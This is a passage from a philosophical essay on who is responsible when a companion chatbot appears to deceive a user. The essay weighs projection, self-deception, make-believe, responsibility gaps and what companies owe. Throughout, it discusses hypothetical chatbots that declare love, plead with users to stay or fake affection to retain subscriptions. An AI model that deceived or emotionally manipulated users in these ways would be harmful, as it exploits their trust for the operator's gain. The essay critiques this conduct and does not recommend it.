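The greater danger is that the machine becomes a scapegoat. Véliz warns that if people treat algorithms as the proper targets of blame, those who design and use them will escape it and have less reason to be careful. Killoran and Park share this worry about companies that say "the algorithm made the decision". Punishing the algorithm wouldn't help, because, as Véliz remarks, locking a robot in a cell could not punish something that doesn't value its freedom. If the company answered Ana's complaint by deleting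 Sam as a punishment, she would lose the character she loved, and the company could still give the same instruction to the next one.

A company could also misuse the idea that blame is information. If it merely logs Ana's anger along with thousands of similar messages and adjusts the product until complaints decline, it is taking Strawson's objective attitude towards her, treating her as something to manage. Killoran and Park want blame to lead to accountability, which requires more. Even if Ana has addressed her complaint to the wrong party, the people who receive it can tell her what they did and why.

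## Whether the user's own projection excuses everyone else

Suppose Ana writes to the company and an employee replies frankly that she brought the care herself to text the company supplied. When she signed up, she read a notice that Sam was an AI, and she has never thought otherwise. She chose Sam's name and temperament, opened the app every evening, and read devotion into Sam's vague messages. The employee adds that a toymaker hasn't lied to a child who weeps when a doll loses an eye.

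Others could have misled Ana even if she contributed a great deal to her idea of a caring Sam. The projection argument therefore doesn't clear them, even in this, its strongest form, where the company infers from what Ana knew and did that the idea came from her, and then that nobody else misled her.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses Jonathan Birch's view that the characters in such conversations are merely projections in the user's mind. If Birch is right, Ana supplied Sam as well as Sam's affection. We could still ask what prompted her to do so. Seeing a face in a cloud or a portrait depends on the viewer's mind, but only the portrait has a painter who wanted people to see a face.

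### Belief, pretence, feeling and self-deception

"Projection" can mean several states of mind, and Ana may have moved between them during the year. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) distinguishes believing something from imagining it by how each interacts with a person's evidence, desires and motives. So we can ask what Ana would do if she learned beyond doubt that Sam had never felt anything.

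| Her state during the year | Her likely reaction |
| --- | --- |
| A false belief that Sam cares | She is shocked and changes her mind |
| Pretence, as with a novel | She has learned nothing new and may carry on |
| A feeling that persists against her belief | She agrees, as she did before, and feels the same |
| Motivated self-deception | She avoids the evidence or looks for reasons to doubt it |

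If Ana falsely believed that Sam cared about her, somebody may have deceived her despite the notice. Telling her "Sam is an AI" doesn't contradict that belief the way "Sam feels nothing" would, especially while people still dispute whether AI systems have feelings. Whether anyone deceived her depends on what people at the company intended or knowingly allowed. For functional deception, it depends on whether the declarations of love persisted because they misled users.

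If Ana was only pretending that Sam cared, nobody deceived her. A reader who cries over Anna Karenina has no grievance against Tolstoy for inventing the character. The update might still upset Ana, as viewers are upset when a favourite series gets worse. But it would be odd for her to complain that Sam never cared, since she would never have believed that it did. So her complaint is some evidence that she wasn't only pretending.

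The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes an owner whose guilt persisted despite her beliefs. Ms Boutchia felt so guilty when a buyer arrived with $850 for her robot dog, Lila, that she decided not to sell. She also felt guilty when she played with her two newer robots, though she said that intellectually you realise they have no feelings. Her guilt is like an optical illusion in which two lines go on looking unequal after you have measured them. On the traditional definition of deception, nobody has deceived Ms Boutchia, because she has no false belief, although Sætra would call her case partial deception. People can still exploit such a feeling. If a company makes Sam plead with Ana whenever she says good night, knowing that she'll feel guilty, Ana can complain of manipulation even if she believes nothing false.

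### When people are to blame for deceiving themselves

*Self-Deception in Human–AI Emotional Relations*, by the University of Warsaw philosopher Emilia Kaczmarek, begins with a man who looks at his AI girlfriend app and says, "Finally, I'm being understood". Kaczmarek describes being seduced by simulated emotions as self-deception in which desires bias beliefs. The man wants someone to understand him, so he concludes too readily that someone does.

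Kaczmarek argues in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?* that even harmless self-deception can be morally problematic, because people have a duty to try not to be wrong about themselves and the world. One reason she gives is that wishful thinking can stop us from noticing that we are hurting someone. She also thinks honesty with oneself is valuable for its own sake. But the duty is only *prima facie*, meaning other considerations can outweigh it, and she thinks breaches will very rarely deserve condemnation.

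Serwis Naukowy UW's *Romance with an illusion* (2025), an account of her work on the university's science news site, explains when they might:

- The person must have had some control over the self-deception. It is especially worrying when it comes from conscious negligence.
- Blame should be in proportion to the person's autonomy and their cognitive, social and emotional abilities.
- Motives matter. Someone may turn to a chatbot after being hurt, or because he expects a partner to admire him unconditionally.
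- Consequences matter too, including which of the person's traits the relationship strengthens and how it affects other people.

Even when people fall short, others may have no standing to criticise them. Ana could reasonably tell herself that she shouldn't settle for a simulation, but that doesn't mean her friend may say it to her if Sam makes her happy and harms nobody.

The company is in an even weaker position to say this. If Ana deceived herself, she failed in a duty to herself, and it is hard to see why that would release the company from its duty to her. The condition about people's abilities also counts against the company, because the users least to blame for deceiving themselves are often those it should have treated most carefully. Kaczmarek considers well-intentioned companions deceptive only in a weak sense, and would rather reserve the term "robotic deception" for clear violations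 of social norms. But she has no doubt that a chatbot is deceptive if its designers use simulated affection to sell the premium version or extract personal data, even when the user knows it is a bot.

### Sparrow's robot dogs

In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002) objects to giving lonely old people robot companions such as Sony's robot dog, AIBO. He observes that people value a pet's company partly because the animal has experiences of its own and returns their affection. A robot has no experiences to share, so he argues that owners who love it as they would a real dog, and not as they might love a car, must believe, at least subconsciously, that it loves them back. Because that belief is false, he thinks they breach a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately when it leads them to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship, and he calls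 the resulting emotions a "morally deplorable sentimentality".

Sparrow accepts that owners delude themselves but still holds the makers responsible for encouraging it. His criticism of owners sounds like a severe version of the projection argument, though he immediately adds that it may be over-dramatic to call their conduct unethical rather than foolish. His main moral charge is against the people who design and make the robots. They act wrongly if they intend buyers to become attached because of false beliefs, and they may do so even if they merely foresee it. He quotes promotional material that called AIBO "a true companion with real emotions and instincts".

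Sparrow's account of the owners faces several objections. People love others who don't love them back, so Ana could love Sam without believing that it loved her, though Sparrow could reply that she must at least believe there is someone there to love. Ms Boutchia denied that her robots had feelings, so Sparrow would have to say that she subconsciously believed they did. This is hard to test, and people can react as if something were true without believing it, just as a visitor can tremble on a glass floor without secretly believing that it will break.

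Sparrow also argues that illusory experiences have no value in a human life. He imagines connecting our grandparents to a machine that makes them think they are at dances and on ski slopes while they lie in a drab nursing home, and says that few people would find this acceptable even if the grandparents were willing. This is disturbing largely because the machine replaces everything else. Spending an hour with Sam after dinner with friends is different, but it might become similar if Sam crowded out those friends over a year.

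Sparrow argues in a later paper, *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, that acting out good behaviour with a robot is at best morally neutral, because virtue requires attention to the difference between representation and reality. He makes an exception for the rare person whom we could forgive for mistaking the robot for a real animal or person. Coeckelbergh (2021) replies in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* by asking, among other things, how much illusion it takes to prevent virtue. Ana has never mistaken Sam for a human being, so if putting up with Sam's repetitions is worthless as an exercise in patience, it can't be because she was wholly deluded.

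### Whether loving a chatbot is beneath her

Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, 2025) also find a failing in the user, but they think she offends against her own dignity. They start from Darwall's idea that people who make claims on each other recognise each other's authority to do so. If Ana treats Sam as entitled to make claims on her, but Sam can't recognise any claim of hers, the recognition is one-sided, which they regard as a kind of submission. They compare this to the legend that Caligula wanted to make his horse Incitatus a consul and have the senators heed its advice. The senators would have debased themselves by deferring to an animal that could not respect them in return.

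On this view, asking a chatbot for the weather forecast is harmless, because the user presupposes no moral attitudes on its part. Asking which news sources to trust is doubtful, since the answer calls for judgement. Companion chatbots are the worst case, because they are made to be treated as friends or lovers. Van der Rijt and his co-authors allow that a companion may relieve loneliness, but answer that putting one's interests above one's dignity is a typical failure of self-respect.

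The objection from dignity is right that something is wrong if Ana sincerely apologises to Sam for going out with friends. But affection need not involve deference. A man who talks tenderly to his wife when she can no longer understand him isn't submitting to her. She is still a person, while Sam, on the sceptic's assumption, never was one, so Ana may be making a mistake that he isn't. But her mistake is about whether anyone is there, and not necessarily about her own rank. The objection applies mainly when she lets Sam's supposed wishes govern her.

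A user's own projection does not excuse the company. Van der Rijt and colleagues write that companies invite, lure and sometimes pressure people into treating chatbots as equals. They consider designing chatbots this way wrong even if every user resisted.

### Magic shows and make-believe

Others deny that the user has to be making a mistake. In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) compares designers with stage magicians, a comparison he takes from Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who had worked for Apple. Tognazzini distinguishes what a magician does, with sleight of hand and trick devices, from what the spectators perceive. He thinks designers may create illusions too, as long as they are honest about it. Magicians play supernatural characters, but they don't claim to be supernatural outside the theatre.

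Coeckelbergh goes further and proposes dropping the contrast between illusion and reality. In his view, designer, user and machine give a performance together, and we should ask whether it is a good one and what it does to people. Since users help to create the performance, he holds them partly responsible for it. This partly supports the company, because Ana did write half of the dialogue. But Coeckelbergh still leaves the designer some responsibility. He notes that companies selling robots deliberately hide the tricks, and that a show becomes problematic if someone claims that the machine really has emotions. Ana's complaint is also hard to state without the contrast he wants to drop, because she objects that "I missed you" wasn't true.

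Mallory keeps that contrast and argues that chatbots' words are literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe. A doll is a prop that directs children to imagine a baby, and the text on Ana's screen directs her to imagine that someone has written to her. Mallory applies this to Weizenbaum's secretary. If she had really believed that DOCTOR was an intelligent being, she should have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and worried about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death and would rather not have a colleague watching.

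Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* reports a similar argument by Tom Roberts of the University of Exeter. People confide in chatbots but have few qualms about wiping their memory or turning them off, which makes sense if they regard the chatbots as fictional characters. Fictionalists can also explain how users think about chatbots between conversations. Just as readers assume that characters go on living between chapters, Ana can imagine Sam going about its day.

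This is probably the right description of many users. But Mallory presents the choice as one between make-believe and mass delusion, which leaves out persistent feelings and self-deception. Mallory also accepts that some people are deluded about bots. The evidence fictionalists cite can also count against them in particular cases. Someone who can't bring herself to delete Sam, or who grieves after an update as though Sam had suffered a brain injury, isn't behaving quite like a reader who can put a story aside when it ends.

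The comparison with an audience fails in other ways too. People at a magic show have bought tickets for an illusion that ends with the show. Ana agreed on the first evening to talk to a chatbot, but the company renewed the illusion every day for a year, sometimes with a good-morning message she hadn't asked for. She began by knowingly playing along, but she could have come to believe the illusion without ever deciding to stop playing.

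She also had no reliable way to tell which sentences belonged to the game. Mallory points out that people get real information from the make-believe, as when someone learns from Siri that a film starts at eight, and Roberts observes that these fictions blend the real with the imaginary. If Sam writes, "Your sister's train is late, and I missed you today", Ana should believe the first half and only imagine the second, but both are written in the same voice. Novels also mix fact and invention, but their readers don't rely on them for practical information like train times.

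Sam's answer when Ana steps out of the game is a better test than the original notice. Suppose she writes, "I'm asking seriously now. Do you actually feel anything for me?" A mind-reader can tell a fan at the stage door that the act was a trick. If Sam replies that it was playing a role and has no feelings, the company has met Tognazzini's condition. If Sam swears that its love is real, and the company set it up to answer that way, the company has kept up the act after Ana sincerely asked for the truth, and has not met the condition.

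Fictionalism therefore gives companies a responsibility. Fisher argues in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* that developers should make clear to users that an AI agent is a fictional individual. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) concludes that fictionalism offers insight into these interactions but doesn't resolve the ethical concerns. That seems right, since people who agree to a pretence haven't agreed to let a company use it to take advantage of them.

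### What the victim of a confidence trick contributes

A widow meets a man online who says he is an engineer working abroad. His letters are short and rather dull, but she is lonely and finds tenderness in them. She ignores her daughter's warnings and sends him her savings. She invented much of the man she loves, but this doesn't excuse the trickster, because he was counting on her to do so.

Every deception depends partly on the victim. If a homeowner tries to catch a thief by packing a bag so that the thief thinks he is leaving, the thief draws the false conclusion himself. If a victim's contribution ruled out deception, nobody could ever be deceived. Responsibility is also not a fixed quantity, so Ana's share does not reduce the company's. If a doctor prescribes the wrong dose and a pharmacist fails to notice, neither can use the other's mistake as an excuse.

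The company can fairly object that the trickster meant to deceive the widow, whereas its staff only wanted to entertain people. If so, Ana may be more like a customer who thinks a polite barista is in love with him. But suppose the barista notices his mistake, sees that he tips well, and starts drawing hearts on his cup. She is now misleading him, even though he first made the mistake without her help.

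The company can also say that the widow had no notice and Ana did. This is the best reason for treating the two cases differently, and it would be a very good one if the notice had addressed what Ana actually got wrong. For her projection to mean that nobody else misled her, all of the following would have to be true:

- Nobody designed Sam's messages to make users believe that it cared, and the messages didn't persist because users believed it.
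- The company had told her plainly that Sam felt nothing, and Sam didn't contradict this when she asked in earnest.
- She was in a position to understand and use that information, as a small child or a person in a severe crisis might not be.
- The people running Sam had no good reason to suspect that users like her believed it cared, or they tried to correct the belief once they had.

The barista's customer meets all these conditions before the hearts appear, with ordinary politeness serving as the notice. Ana might meet them too, if Sam had dropped the role whenever she seriously asked and she had still believed that it loved her. If only some of the conditions hold, her part in the mistake may weaken her complaint without removing it. A user who never asked because she preferred not to know has a weaker complaint than one who asked and was assured by Sam that it was not a game.

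## What designers and companies are responsible for

If Ana's own part in the mistake doesn't clear the company, she can ask what the company is responsible for. At a 2010 meeting on robots held by two UK research councils, people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, by contrast, tell the robots themselves how to behave. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints the five rules with a commentary.

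Under the fourth rule, robots are "manufactured artefacts", so designers should not build them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and people should be able to see that robots are machines. In a plainer version for the public, makers should not use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit these users.

The sceptic argues that nobody deceived Ana because Sam is only an artefact. Boden and colleagues start from the same premise but conclude nearly the opposite, that the people behind an artefact must answer for it because it can't answer for itself.

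### A maker who speaks through a machine

The fourth rule doesn't ban illusions. Boden and colleagues think a robot toy may give comfort, and even a form of companionship, to people who can't keep a pet. They worry that once an owner is attached, the manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs or desires and charge for meeting them. They therefore want anyone who owns or uses a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it is and perhaps what its makers built it to do. They suggest using a visible bar code or a public register, and admit that the fourth rule was the hardest to word.

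By this standard, the notice that Sam was an AI was only a partial disclosure. Ana still didn't know that a filter might be selecting Sam's tenderest replies because they kept people subscribed.

In the toy example, the attachment itself exposes the owner to exploitation, so a company that sells attachment can make its customers vulnerable. Ana may not have been vulnerable when she signed up, but the company can't rely on that to argue that she was not a vulnerable user later.

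The rule assumes that the maker speaks through the artefact. This is plainly right for a talking doll, since somebody chose the words "I love you" and put the recording inside. Boden and colleagues extend the point to robots that learn, writing that if a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame". That is too strong. If Sam is a mere artefact, only people can be to blame for what it does, but it doesn't follow that somebody always is, just as a car's brakes can fail without anyone being to blame.

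Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that if people are responsible and robots aren't, as under the rules, then using a robot replaces a responsible agent with a machine that can't be responsible. If the company had paid people to write to its subscribers, every "I missed you" would have had an author, and Ana could have asked him what he meant. Sam's messages have no such author, so we need to know whether the doll is still a good comparison.

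### Sentences that nobody wrote

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that the manufacturer of a machine that learns often isn't responsible for what the machine does. We usually divide responsibility for a machine according to who controls it. If a man burns his house down while using a candle in the ordinary way, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this division. Matthias imagines an advanced version of the robot dog AIBO that learns to save its battery by galloping. It gallops through the flat, runs into a small child and injures him. Nobody programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

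His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Responsibility for an outcome requires knowledge and control.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine often can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

He supports the second step by describing how the technology works. A programmer could once inspect and correct each line of a program, but a neural network stores its knowledge across many numerical weights that nobody can read in this way. A system that learns by trial and error must also make errors to improve. He writes that the programmer turns from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

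Robert Sparrow, the critic of robot dogs, raised a similar problem about weapons in 2007. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* quotes his example, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. There is no targeting error. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing.

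An engineer at Ana's company could use Matthias's argument and say that no one there wrote "I missed you, how was your sister's wedding?" or could have foreseen it, because no one at the company knew Ana had a sister.

But whether they foresaw the message depends on how we describe it. They didn't foresee its exact words, but they certainly foresaw that Sam would tell users it loved and missed them, because they had instructed the model to play a lover. Ana isn't complaining about the wedding. A man who teaches a parrot to swear and leaves it in his neighbour's garden doesn't know which word she will hear, but he can hardly say that the swearing has nothing to do with him. The update is an even clearer case. The company chose to release it and chose the date, so the model's learning and unpredictability don't excuse that decision, though they might excuse some of its effects.

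The responsibility gap looks more real when even the kind of message is unexpected. Suppose Sam tells Ana that her sister has always despised her, and nothing in the instruction, the training or the tests pointed to anything like it. The usual reply, summarised in *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024), is that the company chose to use a system it knew to be unpredictable. Those who think the gap is real answer that society would lose too much if everyone refused to use such systems. Matthias mentions a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its errors may be acceptable because the alternative is often no diagnosis.

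This defence is much weaker for Sam's declarations of love. Sam could have been warm and attentive without ever claiming to miss Ana, so the company can't say that comforting her required the claim. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the maker of a self-adjusting lift might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of its dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is close to Ana's main complaint.

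### Whether there is a gap at all

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace what the machine did to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame either, then the demand that somebody answer for it was misplaced, and there is no gap. Tigard also points out that we already hold people accountable for things they neither did nor predicted, such as a bite from their dog.

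This removes the gap if "gap" means that someone ought to be to blame and no one is. It does less to address Danaher's worry in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), which is that people will want retribution when no one is a fitting target for it. Ana may want Sam to feel as bad as she does. Tigard can say that this wish has no proper object. Danaher can agree and still see a social problem, because the wish may be strong and persistent even if Tigard is right about responsibility.

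Danaher cites a report for the European Commission on self-driving cars that distinguishes several kinds of responsibility gap, including gaps in accountability (nobody gives a public account of the harm), culpability (nobody deserves blame) and compensation (nobody pays). Ana's company has records, staff and a bank account, so it can give an account of what happened and pay. At most she faces a gap in culpability, if no individual there did anything bad enough to deserve blame.

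Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will do something regrettable whichever she chooses, and leaving such tragic choices to a machine may spare people a burden. When the company told the model to play a lover, it chose a comforting falsehood over a painful truth for all its users at once. The company could say that it faces a tragic choice with every lonely user, but it made that choice itself instead of leaving it to Sam.

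### Intending, foreseeing, profiting and not looking

Ana had come to believe, or half believe, that Sam cared for her. Suppose an investigator searches the company's files to find out why Sam kept declaring its love. What the company owes Ana depends on its role in that belief.

The files might show that the company planned to make users think Sam loves them because users who think so renew their subscriptions. In that case the company used the false belief as a means to get renewals, which is deliberate deception. Danaher asks whose motives Sam's signals really serve, and here they serve the company's. The company owes Ana an admission and an apology for deceiving her, even if the year did her good. It also owes her the money it got by the deception, and compensation if she was worse off.

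The investigator might instead find a memo by a designer who wanted to write a good romance and expected a few users to take it literally. The romance would have worked just as well if nobody had, so the designer foresaw the false belief but didn't intend it. That can be a good excuse. We accept that a dentist causes pain she foresees but doesn't intend, because the tooth needs treatment and she has done what she can to reduce the pain. The company can offer the same excuse only if it took every reasonable step to prevent the false belief. One easy step would be to let Sam drop the role when a user seriously asks whether it has feelings.

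If the company didn't do even that, it owes Ana a correction and an apology for leaving her mistaken. Its excuse also gets weaker as its knowledge becomes more specific. It has less excuse if Ana has written to ask whether any of this is real than if it only expects that someone among a million users will be misled.

A company can profit from a customer's mistake that it neither intended nor could have foreseen, and it may still have to give something back. If a customer accidentally pays a shop twice, the shop should return the second payment, even though it did nothing wrong. Ana paid $90 for nine months that she would otherwise have cancelled, but she did have the use of Sam during that time, so the comparison with the shop supports a partial refund better than a full one. More importantly, the profit gives the company a reason not to ask whether anyone is making the mistake.

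Finally, the files might show that nobody at the company asked whether users were being misled. One employee wrote the persona to entertain people, another noticed that fewer users were leaving, and a third answered emails from users who wanted to know whether Sam got lonely at night. Any of them could have worked out what was happening by talking to the other two. In that case, the company misled Ana through carelessness, though none of the three lied and it didn't deceive her in the traditional sense. It should apologise and compensate her for whatever harm ordinary care would have prevented. If she wasn't harmed, her complaint is less serious than it would be against a liar, because lying to people wrongs them even when it doesn't harm them.

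The company can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that each employee knew only part of what was happening. It decided how to divide the work and who would read the emails, so it partly caused its own ignorance.

### Novels, games and chatbots

*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) considers how much care we should expect from a company that can't control what its product will say next. It compares chatbots with two older kinds of fiction, novels and video games, on four dimensions. Like Mallory, Voinea and colleagues regard conversations with chatbots as games of make-believe. Their title alludes to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself. Reports of suicides among young men followed its publication.

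| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creator's control | Complete over the text, almost none after publication | Sets the rules and can issue updates | Partial over each reply, continuing after release |
| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed | Changes with each user's messages |
| User's part | Reads and interprets | Acts within set limits | Helps to write the story |
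| Experience | In separate sittings | Varies, usually with clear places to stop | Available at any hour, mixed into daily life |

As fiction becomes more interactive, its creators decide less of what the audience will read or see, but Voinea and colleagues think this doesn't make them less responsible for the results. In their view, a chatbot company is no less responsible than a novelist.

They use a deliberately modest standard. People have a duty, which other considerations can outweigh, to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm. A creator's responsibility therefore depends on whether they could foresee the harm and whether they could do something about it. Goethe couldn't watch people read his book, and he could change it only by publishing a revised edition. Game developers can do more. Riot Games, for example, analysed players'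 behaviour in *League of Legends* to detect abuse and intervene automatically.

AI companies can do even more, because they can monitor individual conversations and change the product at any time. A company can predict that some users will become attached, though not which ones. When Replika's chatbots sexually harassed users, the company reduced the chatbots' capacity for erotic roleplay. So although Ana's company controls each sentence less than Goethe did, it is far more able to notice when the sentences are doing harm and to stop them.

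Voinea and colleagues add that many companies deliberately weaken the boundary between fiction and life. A novel has chapters and a last page, whereas a companion chatbot remembers what the user said last week, and its messages appear on a screen that looks like the one she uses to write to her friends. Voinea and colleagues call the result "leaky" fiction. One of their examples is a chatbot that tells a user how much it missed her when she didn't write the day before. People expect to respond when a friend says this, so the remark encourages her to come back. Character.AI, by contrast, warned users that everything its characters say is made up. Such a warning comes closer to correcting Ana's mistake than "Sam is an AI" does, although a company can undermine it with everything else on the screen.

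Under this standard, a company is responsible for what a prudent company could have foreseen. If it were responsible only for what it had noticed, it could avoid responsibility by not monitoring its users. But monitoring can intrude on their privacy. Ana told Sam things she had told nobody else, and she might reasonably prefer that no employee or program search them for signs of dependence. A company that respected this wish could still test Sam before release and interview volunteers. It would know less about Ana in particular, and it would be unfair to judge it as though it had read everything she told Sam.

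The argument also depends on the company keeping control of the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download it. If Ana had run Sam on her own computer, the model's developer could not have watched her conversations or changed her copy. That developer would be closer to Goethe in how much control it had, and would have to take most of its precautions before publishing the weights. Whoever wrote and distributed the persona instruction might then be more responsible than whoever trained the model.

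A duty to prevent harm can't cover falsehoods that left Ana better off, so for those we need the duty not to deceive. Many of the remedies that Voinea and colleagues recommend would serve both duties, such as reminders during use that the character is fictional, and limits on memory or first-person language where these encourage too much attachment. Voinea and colleagues also say that withdrawing the product may be the most responsible course if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them.

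### Wronging someone nobody was thinking of

The company might accept all this and still deny that it wronged Ana. Suppose its staff discussed the danger to teenagers and to people in a mental-health crisis, but carelessly did nothing. Ana is forty, has plenty of friends and understands that Sam is software. The company may say it failed the teenagers but had no reason to think someone like her was at risk.

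This defence has a famous precedent in American law. In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad Company*, a railway employee carelessly pushed a passenger onto a moving train, and the passenger dropped a package that turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion knocked over a scale further along the platform, injuring Mrs Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled against her. He reasoned that the employee may have been careless towards the passenger, but nobody could have foreseen danger to Mrs Palsgraf, so the railway had breached no duty it owed her.

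Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, argues that morality doesn't follow Cardozo's principle. In one of his cases, Ali sets off an explosion in a quarry without fencing it off, although hikers often walk through. Bea, a hiker, escapes unhurt. Cat, who was paragliding miles away, is blown into the quarry by an unforeseeable storm and injured by the explosion. On Cardozo's principle, Ali has wronged Bea, by endangering her, but not Cat. Slavny thinks Ali has wronged Cat too.

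Slavny compares this with a version in which no hikers ever come near the quarry. Ali then had no reason to build a fence, and Cat's injury is just bad luck. Ali should regret it, but his friends could properly console him by saying it wasn't his fault. They couldn't say that in the first version, where he ought to feel guilty and Cat can complain that the injury would never have happened if Ali had done what he owed to the hikers. Slavny remarks that he would rather have his arm broken in an honest accident than in a botched attempt to kill the person next to him.

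He considers two principles that would explain this. Under the broader one, a wrongful act wrongs anyone it harms. Under the narrower one, the harm must also resemble the danger that made the act wrong. The narrower principle seems to fit Ana's case better. If she lets her friendships lapse because she thinks Sam needs her, she suffers the same harm the staff feared for the teenagers. But if she spills hot tea on her hand while laughing at one of Sam's jokes, it would be odd to say that the company's carelessness about teenagers had wronged her.

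Ana probably doesn't need Slavny's argument. Ali can be at fault towards Bea without knowing her name, because he knows that hikers come through. A company that sells a loving companion to adults likewise knows that some of them will take the love seriously, so Ana is more like a hiker than a paraglider. Slavny's argument matters for people who are harder to foresee. Suppose Ana's father, who has dementia, finds the app open on her tablet and spends a month confiding in Sam. Even if the company could not have expected him, it can't dismiss his complaint merely because it was careless only towards its subscribers.

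The argument applies only if there was an actual harm and a fault towards somebody, so it gives Ana no grounds for complaint if the company had taken proper care of everyone. Slavny allows that some wrongs, such as broken promises, may not require fault. If the company had promised that her chats were private and a leak exposed them, she might have a complaint even if its security had been excellent.

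### When the company has answered

Suppose the company does all that anyone could ask. It admits that it misled Ana, apologises, returns the $90 and offers to pay for counselling. She may still lie awake wondering why Sam changed.

Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, call such pain "hermeneutic harm". It comes from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. It is usually a secondary harm, as when a mugging leaves the victim traumatised. It can occur even when the AI system has not malfunctioned and the original event was not objectively harmful.

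Rebera and colleagues say that people make sense of an event by fitting it to what they expect of the world. If the two don't fit, people either revise their understanding of what happened or change their expectations. When another agent has hurt us, we also want to know the motive. They quote Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in apartheid South Africa. She told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive." Ana's loss is hardly comparable, but she has a similar difficulty. She wants to know why Sam stopped loving her, but if Sam is a mere artefact, it never loved her and had no motive.

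The company can tell her what caused the change. How it explains this matters, as Rebera and colleagues show with the case of a woman whose bank uses an AI system to reject her loan application. In one version, the bank sends her a huge data file that she can't interpret, and its technicians can't tell her how particular details affected the decision. In another, the manager invites her in, goes through the application with her, answers her objections and suggests other sources of credit. She still doesn't get the loan, but she can make sense of the refusal, partly because someone has treated her as worth the trouble.

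A conversation would likewise serve Ana better than a list of software changes. But she asked about Sam's motives, and the company can explain only its own. To accept that explanation, she has to give up the idea that there was someone who turned against her.

She might instead decide that Sam still loves her and that the company is stopping it from saying so. This would fit what she had always believed about Sam and might comfort her. Rebera and colleagues say that when a person makes sense of an event, an account's truth matters less than its coherence and its fit with the person's other expectations. That may be right as psychology, but it doesn't determine what the company should tell her. If the company encouraged this story, perhaps while selling her an upgrade to restore Sam, it would relieve her confusion by deceiving her again.

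The company can sincerely apologise only for what its own people did, such as writing the instruction, ignoring the emails and releasing the update without warning. A restaurant can apologise for a waiter who insults a customer, because there is someone who did it. The company can't apologise for Sam in this way. If it made Sam write an apology, that would be one more message expressing a feeling that nobody had.

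Vallor and Vierkant explain why even this may not satisfy her. In their view, holding people responsible works partly because the people we blame are vulnerable to us. A doctor who misses a diagnosis may be unable to say why, but she has to face her patient, and can feel shame and lose her reputation. If an automated system makes the same error, the professional who checks a sample of its results each month may never meet the patient. So many people contribute to such a system that often none is exposed to the victim's anger as the doctor is. Fining the company doesn't change this, and Vallor and Vierkant doubt that it would satisfy victims of serious harm.

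They don't conclude that someone must be found guilty. If you borrow a friend's car and a stranger scrapes it while it is properly parked, you owe her an account of what you saw and some help with the police report, although you did nothing wrong. In the same way, people at the company can owe Ana answers even if none of them deserves blame. It would help if the person who approved the update spoke to her and had the authority to change how the company handles the next one. Picking a junior engineer to take her anger would only make that engineer a scapegoat.

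Whether any of this resolves her complaint depends on what the complaint is. If she objects that someone let her believe for a year that she was loved, the company is the right party to answer her and can do so fully. If she wants Sam to be sorry and to love her again, nobody can give her that, and she may find a payment insulting. No one owed her Sam's love, so the company hasn't broken an obligation by not providing it. But it could foresee that she would want it, and this affects how it should behave before and after an update.

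Suppose the company released the update because it had realised that users were taking the declarations of love seriously. It was right to stop the declarations, but to Ana it looked as if Sam had grown tired of her. The company should have told her beforehand what it would change and why, and given her a chance to ask about it. She would probably still have grieved, but she would not have had to wonder what she had done wrong.

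## Experiments on how people judge machines that lie or do harm

Ana tells three colleagues about Sam. One says Sam lied to her, another blames the company, and the third thinks Ana should have known better. Researchers have collected judgements like these for more than a decade, usually by asking people to read a vignette (a short invented story) and rate its characters. The machines in these experiments delete files, hack banks and complain about heavy furniture. None of them is in a romantic relationship with a person, so applying the results to Sam takes some guesswork.

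### Where blame goes when a machine can't bear it

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as one in which a system deleted a business's data. After some training in what legal fault means, the jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the system, the company that deployed it and the system itself.

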